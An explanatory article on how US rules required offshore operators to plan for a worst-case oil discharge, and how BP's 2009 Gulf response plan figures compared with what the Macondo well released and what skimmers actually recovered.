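# Worst-case discharge planning for offshore drilling before Deepwater Horizon

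## Offshore wells, blowouts and the spill plans the law required

An oil spill response plan explains how a company would deal with oil escaping from its wells, platforms or pipelines. Since 1990 US law has required one from companies that run offshore oil facilities, and a federal agency must approve it. The plan has to address the company's worst-case discharge, a volume the company calculates using a formula in federal rules. BP had an approved response plan for the Gulf of Mexico when its Macondo well went out of control on 20 April 2010. The accident killed eleven people, sank the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and caused the largest oil spill in US history. Other oil companies in the Gulf had filed plans much like BP's.

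### Drilling in deep water

A company drills an exploratory well to find out whether the rock under a stretch of seabed holds oil worth producing. Any oil and gas sit in the pores of the rock, trapped beneath a layer they cannot pass through and squeezed by the weight of everything above. In a deepwater reservoir, the pressure can exceed 10,000 pounds per square inch. Drilling gives the oil and gas a way out, so most of the skill is in keeping them in place until the company is ready to collect them.

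The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the panel President Obama set up in May 2010, describes the procedure step by step. The crew first lowers a steel pipe about three feet across to the seabed, where the sediment is little more than watery mud, and uses jets of seawater to wash the pipe into place. The crew then runs a narrower pipe deeper through the first and pumps cement down the middle. The cement comes back up around the outside and fixes the pipe to the rock. Next, the crew lowers the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves that latches on to the top of the well at the seabed, along with the riser, a long steel tube that connects the preventer to the rig. Everything that enters the well from then on passes through both.

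The crew begins using drilling mud only at this stage. It pumps this dense fluid down the drill pipe, and the mud returns up the outside carrying broken rock. The mud's weight also puts pressure on the bottom of the hole, and the crew adjusts its density to keep that pressure between two limits. If the pressure is lower than that of the fluids in the rock, oil and gas flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. If it is too high, the rock cracks and mud drains into it. Engineers express both limits as a mud density in pounds per gallon. Seawater has a density of 8.6 pounds per gallon, and many deepwater reservoirs need mud of more than 12 to hold back their fluids. BP needed about 14.0 at the bottom of Macondo, some 18,000 feet below sea level, where mud of that density exerts a pressure of roughly 13,000 pounds per square inch.

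Both limits usually rise with depth. Eventually, mud heavy enough to hold back the fluids at the bottom would crack the weaker rock higher up. The crew then stops drilling, lines the hole with steel casing, cements the casing in place and continues with a smaller bit. A finished well therefore narrows in steps, from three feet or more at the top to ten inches or less at the bottom.

A kick that the crew fails to stop can become a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas from the well. The crew has little time to act because gas expands as it rises. Ten barrels of gas at 5,000 feet can become more than 1,000 at the surface. (A barrel is 42 US gallons, about 159 litres.) The crew's last resort is the blowout preventer. Its rubber rings can close around the drill pipe, and one pair of its steel blades can cut through the pipe and seal the well.

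Oil also flows fast from deepwater reservoirs. A good well in shallow water produces a few thousand barrels of oil a day, while deepwater wells commonly produce more than 10,000. Companies went into deep water for those rates, since lower rates would not cover the cost, but a productive well can also release a great deal of oil if it blows out.

Such a well is also hard to reach. The Macondo wellhead was 5,000 feet down, too deep for divers, and the US Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010) describes responders as wholly dependent on remotely operated vehicles and remote sensors to work there. Work at that depth is also slow. The Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer weighed 400 tons, and according to the National Commission's chapter *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the crew needed more than 18 hours to lower a tool from the rig floor to the bottom of the hole. The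 National Academies add that seafloor conditions make a blowout preventer harder to operate and maintain.

Source control means stopping or capturing the flow at the well, as opposed to cleaning up oil on the water. If the blowout preventer fails, one remedy is a relief well, a second well that meets the first deep underground so that a crew can plug the first. BP had allowed 100 days to drill each of its two planned wells at the Macondo site, which gives some idea of how long a relief well takes.

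### The Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act

The duty to plan for a worst-case discharge arose from a tanker accident. In March 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and lost about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, amending the Clean Water Act. For Prince William Sound, the section of the US Code headed *Equipment and personnel requirements under tank vessel and facility response plans* requires escort vessels able to skim oil, barges to receive it, heavy-duty boom (floating barrier) and a local organisation with enough trained people to begin removing a worst-case discharge immediately.

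The general duty, which covers tankers and offshore facilities nationwide, is looser. As the Coast Guard summarised it when writing its tanker rules, the owner or operator must prepare and submit a plan for responding "to the maximum extent practicable" to a worst-case discharge, or to a substantial threat of one. The operator must also arrange in advance, by contract or some other approved means, for private crews and equipment to be available.

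The US Code defines a tanker's worst-case discharge as the loss of its entire cargo in adverse weather. For an offshore facility, it is "the largest foreseeable discharge in adverse weather conditions." Unlike the size of a tanker's cargo, the amount a well could spill is not known in advance, so regulators had to supply a formula.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Oil-Spill Response Requirements for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line* (2006) defines "maximum extent practicable" as within the limits of available technology and the physical limits of personnel, when responding to a worst-case discharge in adverse weather. Adverse weather covers fog, wind, currents and seas that make clean-up difficult, but not a hurricane, in which responding would be dangerous or impossible. The standard is therefore what existing equipment and crews could manage in bad weather, with no fixed share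 of the oil that the operator has to recover. Yet the same rules begin by requiring the plan to demonstrate that the operator can respond "quickly and effectively" whenever oil escapes, which sounds much firmer.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency then in charge of offshore drilling, wrote the rules. Congress had barred anyone from using a facility to handle oil after 18 February 1993 without having submitted a plan, and MMS issued an interim rule in time for that deadline. Its permanent rule, *Response Plans for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line* (1997), followed on 25 March and took effect that June. MMS had received 32 letters on its draft and made several concessions. For instance, it let operators review their plans every two years instead of annually, and certify that they had contracts with clean-up firms instead of sending copies. These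 rules, largely unchanged, still governed BP's plan in 2010.

A plan under the 1997 rules had a core section, which named the people in charge and set out what they would do in a spill, and six appendices. They covered:

- the equipment available,
- the contracts for it,
- the worst-case discharge scenario,
- the use of dispersants (chemicals that break oil into droplets),
- the burning of oil on the water,
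- training and drills.

In the scenario, the operator had to give its discharge figure with supporting calculations, show where the oil might drift and what it might harm, and list the equipment it would send, with the hours needed to find, load, transport and deploy it. For a drilling facility, it also had to show how it would sustain the response through a blowout lasting 30 days. The rules did not require an appendix on source control, but they expressly left in place the operator's duty to stop a spill at its source.

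### Who did what

The operator, the company with the right to drill on a lease, must plan for spills, but it can hire others to do the drilling. BP was the operator at Macondo, and its engineers in Houston designed the well and specified how to drill it. One contractor, Transocean, supplied the rig and most of the crew, and another, Halliburton, pumped the cement. When oil escapes, the operator becomes the "responsible party" under the law and must take part in the clean-up and pay for it.

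Operators did not necessarily write their own response plans either. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) carries the copyright line of The Response Group, a Texas contractor. BP also relied on that firm more than on anyone else to predict where spilled oil would drift. ExxonMobil's *Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) for the Gulf came from the same contractor.

Operators hired contractors called spill removal organisations to do the work on the water. These contractors keep vessels, boom and skimmers (machines that collect oil from the surface) ready for use. Under BP's plan, staff were to notify one of them, the Marine Spill Response Corporation, and call on others as required. Because several operators could cite the same organisation in their plans, the rules required MMS to check the contractors' inventories periodically to ensure they had enough equipment for the combined needs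 of all the operators that cited them.

MMS had other business with the operators. It leased them their tracts and collected the government's revenue from them. BP paid it a little over $34 million for the Macondo lease alone. MMS also reviewed the plans for drilling on those tracts and approved the response plans. (Since 2011 response plans have gone to a successor agency, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.)

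The Coast Guard's role began mainly once oil was in the water. Under the National Contingency Plan, the federal government's standing plan for oil and chemical spills, a Coast Guard officer directs the response to a spill in coastal waters and can give orders to the responsible party, whose staff and contractors do much of the work. According to the *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, this arrangement had been used for about 1,500 spills a year since 1990.

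### The regional plan and the exploration plan

The 1997 rules let an operator file one regional response plan for all its facilities in a Minerals Management Service (MMS) region, such as the Gulf of Mexico, instead of a separate plan for each well. With MMS's consent, the operator could group facilities when calculating response times and equipment needs and when choosing its worst-case discharge scenarios. In 2002, MMS explained how to prepare a regional plan for the Gulf in a notice to lessees, a guidance letter on how to comply with a rule.

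Before drilling an exploratory well, the operator also had to file a separate exploration plan for particular wells on a lease. It described where the wells would be, which rig would drill them, what the seabed was like and how drilling might affect the surroundings. From 1997, an operator with an approved regional spill response plan could refer to it in the exploration plan instead of writing a new response plan for the site.

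BP used this option at Macondo. Its *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) proposed two wells in 4,992 feet of water, 48 miles from the nearest land. The document referred to BP's regional plan for spill containment and cleanup equipment, and noted that MMS inspected the stockpiles. MMS received the exploration plan on 23 February 2009 and approved it on 6 April.

BP first issued the regional plan in December 2000 and released a new revision on 30 June 2009, nearly three months after MMS had cleared the Macondo wells. The next review was due two years later, so the June 2009 revision was current when the well blew out.

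### Macondo, 2008 to 2010

In March 2008, BP acquired the lease to a nine-square-mile block that it knew relatively little about. A Transocean rig called the Marianas began drilling in October 2009 and had reached 9,090 feet when Hurricane Ida drove it off the site and damaged it. The Deepwater Horizon arrived to replace it on 31 January 2010.

By early April the crew had reached oil-bearing rock. On 9 April the mud cracked the formation and began to drain away. The crew plugged the fractures, but BP's engineers concluded that they had almost no room left between the two pressure limits and stopped at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200. They judged that the reservoir held at least 50 million barrels, enough to justify a final string of casing through which BP could later produce the oil.

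The well blew out on 20 April, while the crew was finishing the job. Gas reached the rig and exploded that evening, killing eleven of the people on board. Federal investigators identified the failure of the cement barrier in the last casing string as a central cause, Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011).

Attempts to close the blowout preventer failed. By 21 April BP was already discussing a relief well, according to Snow's *MMS shortcomings changed government response to Macondo well oil spill*. The rig sank on 22 April, and the Coast Guard dates the continuous discharge of oil into the Gulf from that day. On 29 April the Secretary of Homeland Security declared the country's first Spill of National Significance, according to the *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*. The flow stopped on 15 July. The spill is usually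 said to have lasted 87 days, counting from the day of the explosion, and the government estimates that the well released 4.9 million barrels of oil in that time.

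## What the worst-case discharge figure measured

In a response plan, the worst-case discharge from a well was the oil that could escape in one day, rather than all the oil that could escape before anyone stopped it, which is what people ordinarily mean by the worst case for a spill.

### The formula

The calculation depended on the kind of facility. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining the volume of oil of your worst case discharge scenario* (1997), the operator of a production platform had to add up:

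- the capacity of all the storage tanks and flow lines on the platform,
- the oil that would leak from a break in any connected pipeline,
- one day's flow from an uncontrolled blowout of the platform's highest-capacity well.

For exploratory drilling, the worst-case discharge was the volume that could flow from an uncontrolled blowout in a day. An operator that did not know the reservoir's characteristics had to consider those of similar reservoirs in the area and explain why it chose them. For a pipeline, the operator multiplied the highest flow rate of the past year by the time needed to detect a leak and shut the line, then added the oil that would drain out afterwards.

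A well can flow for months, unlike a tank or a closed pipeline, which eventually runs dry. The rules covered this with the separate 30-day duty. eCFR's *What information must I include in the "Worst case discharge scenario" appendix?* gives its current wording. The operator has to plan first for the initial volume, when its crews arrive, and then for the continuing flow. It does not have to multiply the daily figure by 30 and plan for the total.

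The daily figure made some sense because regulators also rated skimmers in barrels per day. The rules, as reprinted in 2012 under the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), direct operators to use that rating to decide whether they have enough equipment for the worst-case discharge. The length of a blowout would hardly matter if skimmers could collect each day's flow within the day for as long as the well flowed. In a real spill, some oil escapes the skimmers every day and accumulates.

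The formula also counted only one well per platform. A hurricane that topples a platform can damage several.

Another rule requires operators to show that they could pay for a spill. It starts from the same calculation but sets the worst case for a well at four times the first day's uncontrolled flow, according to the text on the legal reference site FindLaw. The same well can therefore have a different official worst-case figure for financial purposes than for planning clean-up equipment.

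### How engineers estimate a blowout rate

Engineers cannot measure a blowout in advance, so they calculate it, starting with the rock. To a first approximation, the flow into a well is proportional to the difference between the pressure in the reservoir and the pressure at the bottom of the hole:

flow = productivity index × (reservoir pressure − pressure at the bottom of the well)

The productivity index is the number of barrels a day that the rock yields for each pound per square inch (psi) of pressure difference. It is higher where the oil-bearing layer is thick and fluids pass through it easily, and lower where the oil is viscous. Engineers can measure the index directly with a flow test on a finished well, but before drilling they have to estimate it from similar reservoirs.

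To bring the oil up the well, the pressure at the bottom must support the column of oil and gas above it and overcome both friction and the pressure of the sea at the outlet. Friction grows roughly with the square of the flow, so a faster flow needs higher pressure at the bottom to drive the oil up. But it also needs lower pressure there to draw oil out of the rock. Engineers solve for the only rate that satisfies both conditions.

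In an invented example, the reservoir pressure is 12,000 psi, the weight of the oil and gas in the well offsets 3,300 psi of it, and the pressure of the seawater offsets another 2,200. That leaves 6,500 psi to move the oil. With a productivity index of 50 barrels a day per psi, a flow of 50,000 barrels a day uses 1,000 psi in the rock. If friction in the pipe uses the other 5,500 psi at that rate, the well flows at 50,000 barrels a day. Doubling the productivity index raises the flow only to about 52,000, because most of the pressure is lost to friction in the pipe. Making the pipe 50% wider raises the flow to about 119,000, because friction falls steeply as a pipe gets wider.

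The result therefore depends heavily on what the engineer assumes is obstructing the flow. A clear hole can release far more than one partly blocked by drill pipe, cement or a half-closed blowout preventer. The rule required operators to consider casing and tubing sizes for a producing well, but for a drilling operation it mentioned only the reservoir.

Even with good data, estimates of a well's flow carry large uncertainty. During the spill, one government team modelled the flow from the Macondo reservoir into the well, and another modelled the flow from there to the Gulf. According to the Department of the Interior's *Scientific Teams Complete Peer-Reviewed Assessment of Oil Flow Rate Methodologies* (2011), attempts to model the well with the industry's own data gave a wide range of results, only some of them close to the final estimate. An operator calculating a worst-case figure before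 drilling has much less data than those teams had.

### BP's figures

In Appendix H of its June 2009 response plan, BP worked through three worst-case discharges. The smallest was from a pipeline in the South Pass area, less than ten miles from shore. BP ran two computer models, whose results were within 15 percent of each other, and used the higher result of 28,033 barrels.

The next case was Thunder Horse, a production platform 68 miles offshore. BP counted 21,400 barrels in tanks, 2,000 in flow lines, 13,000 from a pipeline break and 141,000 from a day's production by the well, a total of 177,400. The well accounts for about four-fifths of the total and is the only source that would still be flowing the next day.

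The largest worst-case discharge was BP's estimate of 250,000 barrels a day for an exploratory well it planned to drill in block 462 of Mississippi Canyon, the same area of the Gulf as Macondo. BP based the figure on the expected thickness of the reservoir and on past productivity indexes for rocks of the same age, and said its calculations followed formulas in the MMS regulations. Those regulations list factors to consider but contain no formula for the flow of a blowout. They also required supporting calculations, but the copy BP gave Congress does not include the thickness, the indexes or the arithmetic beside the figure.

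BP said in its exploration plan, quoted in Unredacted's *The Deepwater Horizon* (2010), that an uncontrolled blowout at Macondo itself could release 162,000 barrels a day.

The table below shows the total discharge these figures imply if the wells flow at a constant rate for 30 days. The rules did not require this calculation.

| Case | BP's worst-case discharge, in barrels | Volume after 30 days, in barrels |
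|---|---|---|
| South Pass pipeline | 28,033 | 28,033 |
| Thunder Horse platform | 177,400 | 4.27 million |
| Exploratory well, Mississippi Canyon 462 | 250,000 | 7.5 million |
| Macondo exploratory well | 162,000 | 4.86 million |

In the Mississippi Canyon case, BP drops "per day" partway through. Its summary gives a discharge of 250,000 barrels of crude oil per day, but the table that follows lists 250,000 barrels as the "total worst case discharge". Two pages later, BP lists the equipment it would consider to cope with "an initial spill of 250,000 bbls". Using a weathering model, BP estimated that 5 percent of the oil would evaporate or disperse naturally within 12 hours, leaving 237,500 barrels on the water. That calculation treats the blowout as if it released all the oil at once. At BP's daily rate, the well would have released only 125,000 barrels after 12 hours and would still be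 flowing.

BP gave some figures that covered later days. It stated its skimming capacity as a daily rate and estimated that two of the dispersant aircraft could treat 6,080 to 7,600 barrels of oil on "each subsequent day," or about 3 percent of the daily flow. But the written scenario contains no 30-day total and no estimate of how much oil would be on the water after a week or a month.

### What Macondo released

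*The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft working paper by the National Commission's staff, describes how the first official estimates were far too low. On 23 April 2010, before anyone had inspected the riser, the Coast Guard admiral in charge said that no oil was coming from the riser or the wellhead. Remotely operated vehicles then found two leaks in the riser.

| Date in 2010 | Official estimate, in barrels a day |
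|---|---|
| 24 April | up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | 5,000 |
| 27 May | 12,000 to 19,000 |
| 10 June | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| 15 June | 35,000 to 60,000 |
| 2 August | 62,000 at first, falling to 53,000 |

The estimate of 1,000 barrels a day apparently came from BP, without supporting documents. The estimate of 5,000, which remained the official figure for a month, appears to have come from a one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) who had watched the plume at the broken end of the riser. The scientist assumed an opening 40 centimetres across, a speed of 15 centimetres per second and a mixture that was half oil. This gives about 1,630 cubic metres of fluid a day, including a little over 5,000 barrels of oil. The note allowed for speeds of up to 30 centimetres per second, which would have doubled the result, and it left out the second leak. The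 scientist called the result very rough and meant it as a warning that the flow was several times 1,000 barrels a day.

Outside scientists came much closer once they had data. BP released a 30-second video of the main leak on 12 May, and Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, tracked the billows in the plume from frame to frame. After BP released video of the second leak, he told Congress that the well was losing about 50,000 barrels of oil a day. The government then set up the Flow Rate Technical Group, which included Wereley. The Department of the Interior's *The Ongoing Administration-Wide Response to the Deepwater BP Oil Spill* (2010) presented the group's first range, 12,000 to 19,000 barrels a day, as its best initial estimate of the lower and upper boundaries. The National Commission staff reported that some members had calculated maximums above 50,000 barrels,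 and that the government did not release those figures.

The final estimate is based on pressure readings. On 14 July, the day before the flow stopped, all the remaining oil was leaving through one opening in the capping stack, a set of valves that crews had fitted on top of the well. Government scientists used the pressure inside the stack to calculate a flow of 52,700 barrels a day. When crews closed the stack, the pressure settled about 2,000 psi below what the scientists had expected, a sign that the reservoir had lost that much pressure during the spill. Working backwards, they estimated a flow of 62,200 barrels for the first day and 4.93 million barrels overall, give or take 10 percent. That total includes oil that BP captured at the wellhead, and about 4.2 million barrels entered the water.

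Independent work supports these numbers. Researchers from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution measured the leaks with sonar on 31 May and calculated a flow of 59,200 barrels a day. *Review of flow rate estimates of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill* (2012) put the rate at roughly 50,000 to 70,000 barrels a day and the total at about 5 million barrels before subtracting what BP collected. In January 2015, the federal court that heard the government's case against BP found a lower total of 4.0 million barrels released from the reservoir, of which 3.19 million reached the Gulf.

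### Whether BP understated the worst case

While the oil was still flowing, some critics who read Appendix H concluded that BP had planned for too small a spill. The Environmental Defense Fund (2010) treated the 177,400 barrels for Thunder Horse as the total that would leak, and compared it with government estimates that Macondo had already leaked between 548,000 and 1.12 million barrels. PEER, a group that supports environmental whistleblowers, called BP's projections of the maximum spill size "wildly optimistic."

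Comparing the figures in the same units shows that the charge is wrong. BP's daily figure for Macondo was about 2.6 times the government's estimate of the peak flow, and its figure for the Mississippi Canyon well was four times that estimate. The Environmental Defense Fund compared one day's oil with several weeks' worth. It also used the figure for a production platform, although Appendix H had a larger one for an exploratory well. BP made the first mistake more likely by labelling 177,400 barrels the "total."

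Over 30 days, BP's figure of 162,000 barrels a day comes to 4.86 million barrels, within 2 percent of the government's estimate for everything Macondo released. The match is a coincidence, since the real well flowed more slowly for nearly three times as long. But an operator that had prepared for 30 days at BP's stated rate would have prepared for about as much oil as the well released.

Holly Doremus, an environmental law professor at Berkeley, read the appendix more accurately in a blog post that summer, *Another information gap in the Gulf*. Doremus pointed out that 250,000 barrels a day was more than anyone then thought was coming out of the well, and argued that BP was optimistic about what it could do about such a flow. BP claimed it could skim 491,721 barrels a day, so the high discharge figure did not reveal a shortage of skimming capacity.

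The 30-day limit is a better target for criticism, though the regulator set it. BP had allowed 100 days for each planned well, and at that pace a relief well at Macondo would take more than three times as long as the limit. If crews could not close the well from above, the blowout was likely to outlast the period BP was required to plan for. Macondo flowed for 84 days after the rig sank.

The responders made little use of BP's figure. Soon after the explosion, the Coast Guard asked MMS and BP for the worst-case discharge, and both answered 162,000 barrels a day. A senior official told the National Commission staff that the Coast Guard did not find the number credible. By 23 April it was working with a new range of 64,000 to 110,000 barrels a day, and by early May BP had lowered its worst case to 60,000. Officials said throughout that they were preparing for a worst case rather than for the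 official estimates of 1,000 or 5,000 barrels a day, but they never told the public how large that worst case was.

### A worst case is not a forecast

BP had calculated how much oil a well there could release if nothing controlled it, but the Coast Guard wanted to know how much this well might be releasing through a damaged blowout preventer and wrecked riser. In May BP gave congressional investigators an internal document with estimates closer to what the Coast Guard needed. It put the expected flow at 5,000 to 40,000 barrels a day and the theoretical maximum at 60,000, rising to about 100,000 if the blowout preventer and wellhead came off. These figures are all forecasts for a well in a known condition, and they differ mainly in what is blocking the flow.

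Nor did the worst-case discharge describe a typical accident. BSEE later commissioned a study of the figures in operators' plans, Buchholz, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *Task 1: Worst Case Discharge Analysis*. They cite a review of 288 incidents between 1956 and 2010 in which crews lost control of a well. Only eight of them put oil into the environment. Blowouts also tend to be short. In the international data that the study tabulates, a quarter lasted no more than 12 hours and 31 percent lasted more than five days. (The study's text puts the share under five days at 96 percent, apparently by adding up every column of the table, including the one for longer blowouts.)

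The figure did not measure how likely a blowout was either. BP's 2009 exploration plan gave the figure of 162,000 barrels a day and, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, also suggested that an accident causing a giant spill was unlikely or virtually impossible. These statements are compatible because the figure measures only how much oil a blowout could release. Checking BP's claim about likelihood would have required evidence of how often wells blow out, which the worst-case calculation does not use. Buchholz and colleagues quote an estimate by researchers at the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, another Interior Department agency, that a blowout of a million barrels or more can be expected in US federal waters once every 165 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 41 to more than 500 years. That is a chance of about 0.6 percent in any year, based on data that include Macondo.

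The percentages in Appendix H apply only if a spill has already happened. For example, BP gave a 21 percent chance that oil from the Mississippi Canyon well would reach Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana, within 30 days. That figure came from a government model of winds and currents.

### The calculation after 2010

The Interior Department tightened the requirements for the calculation while Macondo was still flowing. Notice to lessees 2010-N06, which took effect on 18 June 2010, required operators to include a blowout scenario in their exploration and development plans. An earlier notice had exempted many Gulf operators from this. The scenario had to estimate the blowout's flow rate, total volume and maximum duration, as well as how long a relief well would take and whether a rig was available to drill it. Operators also had to provide their assumptions and calculations and justify their choice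 of any comparable reservoir, so they could no longer submit a figure such as 250,000 with only a sentence of explanation.

A later plan for the same oil shows the change. LLOG proposed to drill from the neighbouring block into reservoirs beneath the Macondo lease. E&P reported that the company's required estimate was a blowout lasting 109 days and releasing 2.23 million barrels, an average of about 20,000 barrels a day. That daily rate is an eighth of BP's, but the filing also gives the duration and the total, which readers could not have learned from Appendix H. Regulators still send filings back over this point. BP's *Supplemental Development Operations Coordination Document* (2026), for another Mississippi Canyon well, lists a February revision that added a worst-case discharge table.

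The notice did not change the response-plan formula. FindLaw's *Determining the volume of oil of your worst case discharge scenario* shows the section still in force in January 2025, and the 30-day duty was in the rules in July 2026. An operator's filings can therefore include a figure for a full-length blowout of the well and a one-day figure for the response.

Buchholz and colleagues show how far a blowout's total spill can exceed its daily discharge. In the Gulf plans they sampled, the worst-case daily figures ranged from 4 to 476,000 barrels. The average was 59,690 in the central Gulf, close to Macondo's daily flow, and 13,784 in the western Gulf. They then modeled nine hypothetical blowouts around the country, assuming that each would flow without clean-up until a relief well could stop it. The largest, in Mississippi Canyon, released 449,000 barrels a day for 182 days, for a total of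 81.7 million barrels, more than 16 times the government's total for Macondo.

That is an extreme case, and the study gives no probability for it. In the Californian scenario, the well flows at only 5,200 barrels a day, which would come to 156,000 barrels over 30 days. But the simulated spill lasted 170 days and reached 884,000 barrels, because no rig on the West Coast could drill the relief well.

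## Recovery capacity on paper and at sea

For the exploratory well in Mississippi Canyon, BP's response plan listed skimmers with a combined capacity of 491,721 barrels a day, nearly twice the worst-case discharge. During the spill, skimmers collected roughly 1,700 barrels of oil a day. Much of the gap comes from the formula that federal rules required operators to use to calculate skimmer capacity.

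### How the rules credit a skimmer

A weir skimmer floats with its lip just below the surface, so the top layer spills over the lip and a pump sends it to a tank. Other skimmers use drums, discs, brushes or mops made of a material that oil sticks to better than water does, and a scraper or roller strips the oil off. Oil at sea usually spreads too thin for any of these to work well on its own, so vessels tow boom in a V or U shape to gather the oil in front of the skimmer.

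The rules credit an operator for only one part of this system, the skimmer's pumping rate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating response equipment effective daily recovery capacities*, an operator multiplies the manufacturer's rated throughput over 24 hours by 20 percent:

effective daily recovery capacity = rated throughput per hour × 24 × 0.20

A skimmer rated at 1,000 barrels an hour could in theory pump 24,000 barrels a day, but the operator may count only 20 percent of that, or 4,800 barrels. The operator adds up the results for all its skimmers and compares the total with its worst-case discharge. Under the rule, the 20 percent factor allows for daylight, sea state, temperature, the oil's viscosity, and emulsification (the mixing of water into the oil). To use a different factor, an operator must support it with measurements from real spills or tests.

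The rating is a weak starting point. Manufacturers supply it and typically measure it by pumping water, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *A Review of Genwest's Final Report on Effective Daily Recovery Capacity (EDRC)* (2013).

The formula was regulators' first attempt to quantify recovery equipment after the Exxon Valdez spill. BSEE's *Effective Daily Recovery Capacity (EDRC) Project* notes that the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency also use the formula, and that the formula determined how spill removal organisations first invested in equipment. Because only pump ratings earned credit, contractors had more reason to buy powerful pumps than to spend money on finding or storing oil.

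### What BP claimed

Appendix H of BP's plan gives a recovery capacity for each of its three scenarios, based mainly on skimmers from two contractors, the Marine Spill Response Corporation and the National Response Corporation. BP described these figures as "derated", meaning it had already applied the 20 percent factor, so the skimmers listed for the Mississippi Canyon well had a combined rating of about 2.5 million barrels a day before derating.

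| Scenario | Worst-case discharge, in barrels | Skimming capacity, in barrels a day | Capacity divided by discharge | Temporary storage, in barrels | Time to fill storage at full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Pass pipeline | 28,033 | 81,877 | 2.9 | 97,864 | 29 hours |
| Thunder Horse platform | 177,400 | 339,207 | 1.9 | 278,030 | 20 hours |
| Exploratory well, Mississippi Canyon 462 | 250,000 | 491,721 | 2.0 | 299,066 | 15 hours |

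Anyone reviewing the plan could have found the storage problem by division. At 491,721 barrels a day, the skimmers for the Mississippi Canyon well would fill all the listed storage in about 15 hours. Holly Doremus raised this in July 2010, asking where the oil was supposed to go after that. If the skimmers recovered only the 250,000 barrels a day that the well would release in BP's scenario, the storage would still fill in 29 hours, even if they picked up no water. Barges would then have to take away nearly a full load every day for as long as the well flowed, and BP's written scenario does not explain how.

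Doremus also called the plan inconsistent because it gave a recovery capacity of 339,207 barrels a day in one scenario and 491,721 in another. This criticism is weaker, since BP listed equipment separately for each scenario and could reasonably send more skimmers to a bigger spill.

BP's dispersant figures were much smaller. It assumed that one gallon of dispersant would treat 20 gallons of oil with 90 percent effectiveness, so each gallon sprayed would disperse 18 gallons of oil. Two aircraft carrying 3,200 gallons between them and flying four trips each would spray 12,800 gallons a day. That would disperse 230,400 gallons of oil, or 5,486 barrels, the plan's lower figure for that pair. With five trips each, they would disperse 6,857 barrels. A second pair of aircraft would bring the total to between 11,600 and 14,500 barrels a day once all four were flying a full schedule. That is about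 5 or 6 percent of the Mississippi Canyon discharge, so the plan depended on skimming.

### What the skimmers collected

Two days after the explosion, BP said on its website that it could skim more than 171,000 barrels a day, "with more available if needed," according to ProPublica's *Reality of Response Lags Behind BP's Promises About Oil Skimmers*. By early July, the Washington Post reported that skimming had averaged less than 900 barrels a day. PBS's *Oil Spill Update* (2010) repeated the Post's totals of 67,143 barrels skimmed and 238,095 burned, which together equal about 60 percent of what BP had told regulators it could skim in one day.

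Those running totals were rough because skimmers take in a lot of water. On 11 July, for example, the Department of the Interior reported that crews at the well site had used good weather to skim 25,500 barrels in 24 hours. But that was oily water, and perhaps a fifth of it was oil.

The most complete account is the federal oil budget, in which government and outside scientists estimated what had happened to the 4.9 million barrels released by 14 July. They published a first version in August 2010 and a peer-reviewed revision in November. The table gives the percentages from the Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Federal Interagency Group Issues Peer-Reviewed 'Oil Budget' Technical Documentation* (2010) and their approximate equivalents in barrels.

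| What happened to the oil | August estimate | November estimate | Barrels, from November estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP captured it at the well | 17% | 17% | 830,000 |
| Crews burned it | 5% | 5% | 250,000 |
| Crews skimmed it | 3% | 3% | 150,000 |
| Dispersants broke it up | 8% | 16% | 780,000 |
| It dispersed naturally | 16% | 13% | 640,000 |
| It evaporated or dissolved | 25% | 23% | 1.1 million |
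| Other, including oil on beaches, tar balls and slicks | 26% | 23% | 1.1 million |

The skimming estimate is uncertain because crews knew how much liquid they had pumped aboard, but nobody had supplied measurements of how much of it was oil. The Federal Interagency Solutions Group's *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010) therefore relied on earlier studies, in which oil or emulsion made up an average of 33 percent of the liquid that skimmers recovered in waves. Because emulsion contains water, the scientists assumed that 20 percent of the skimmed liquid was oil, with a range of 10 to 40 percent. That comes to about 1,700 barrels of oil a day over the spill, with a range of about 850 to 3,400. Even the highest figure is less than 1 percent of the 491,721 barrels a day in BP's plan.

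Skimmers could not collect oil that BP had captured at the wellhead, that had evaporated or that had dispersed deep underwater, so comparing skimmed oil with everything the well released slightly understates their performance. If only the burned, skimmed and "other" oil is counted, skimmers collected about a tenth, or somewhat more if a good part of the "other" oil never floated. BP had listed eight times the skimming capacity it would have needed for Macondo's highest daily flow.

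The Coast Guard's *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011) counts 835 skimmers in the response, so the shortfall was not due to a lack of machines. On the oil budget's central estimate, each skimmer collected an average of about 180 barrels over the entire spill, although many worked near the shore, where there was less oil.

### Burning, dispersants and an earlier blowout

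Burning removed more oil than skimming did and used far fewer vessels. Pairs of boats towed 500-foot lengths of fireproof boom in a U shape, collected oil at the closed end and set it alight. One boom could hold 500 to 1,000 barrels, which often burned within an hour and left almost nothing to store. Crews carried out 411 burns, and on the busiest day they burned 59,550 barrels, nearly a quarter of all the oil burned during the spill. The scenarios in Appendix H contain no estimate for burning.

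Estimates for dispersants vary much more. The oil budget doubled its figure for the share of oil chemically dispersed, from 8 percent in August to 16 percent in November, and gave a range of 10 to 29 percent. The scientists assumed that dispersant sprayed on the surface was 10 percent effective, while BP had assumed 90 percent. At the same ratio of one gallon of dispersant to 20 gallons of oil, a gallon would disperse two gallons instead of 18. The scientists assumed that a gallon injected at the wellhead would disperse about 40 gallons.

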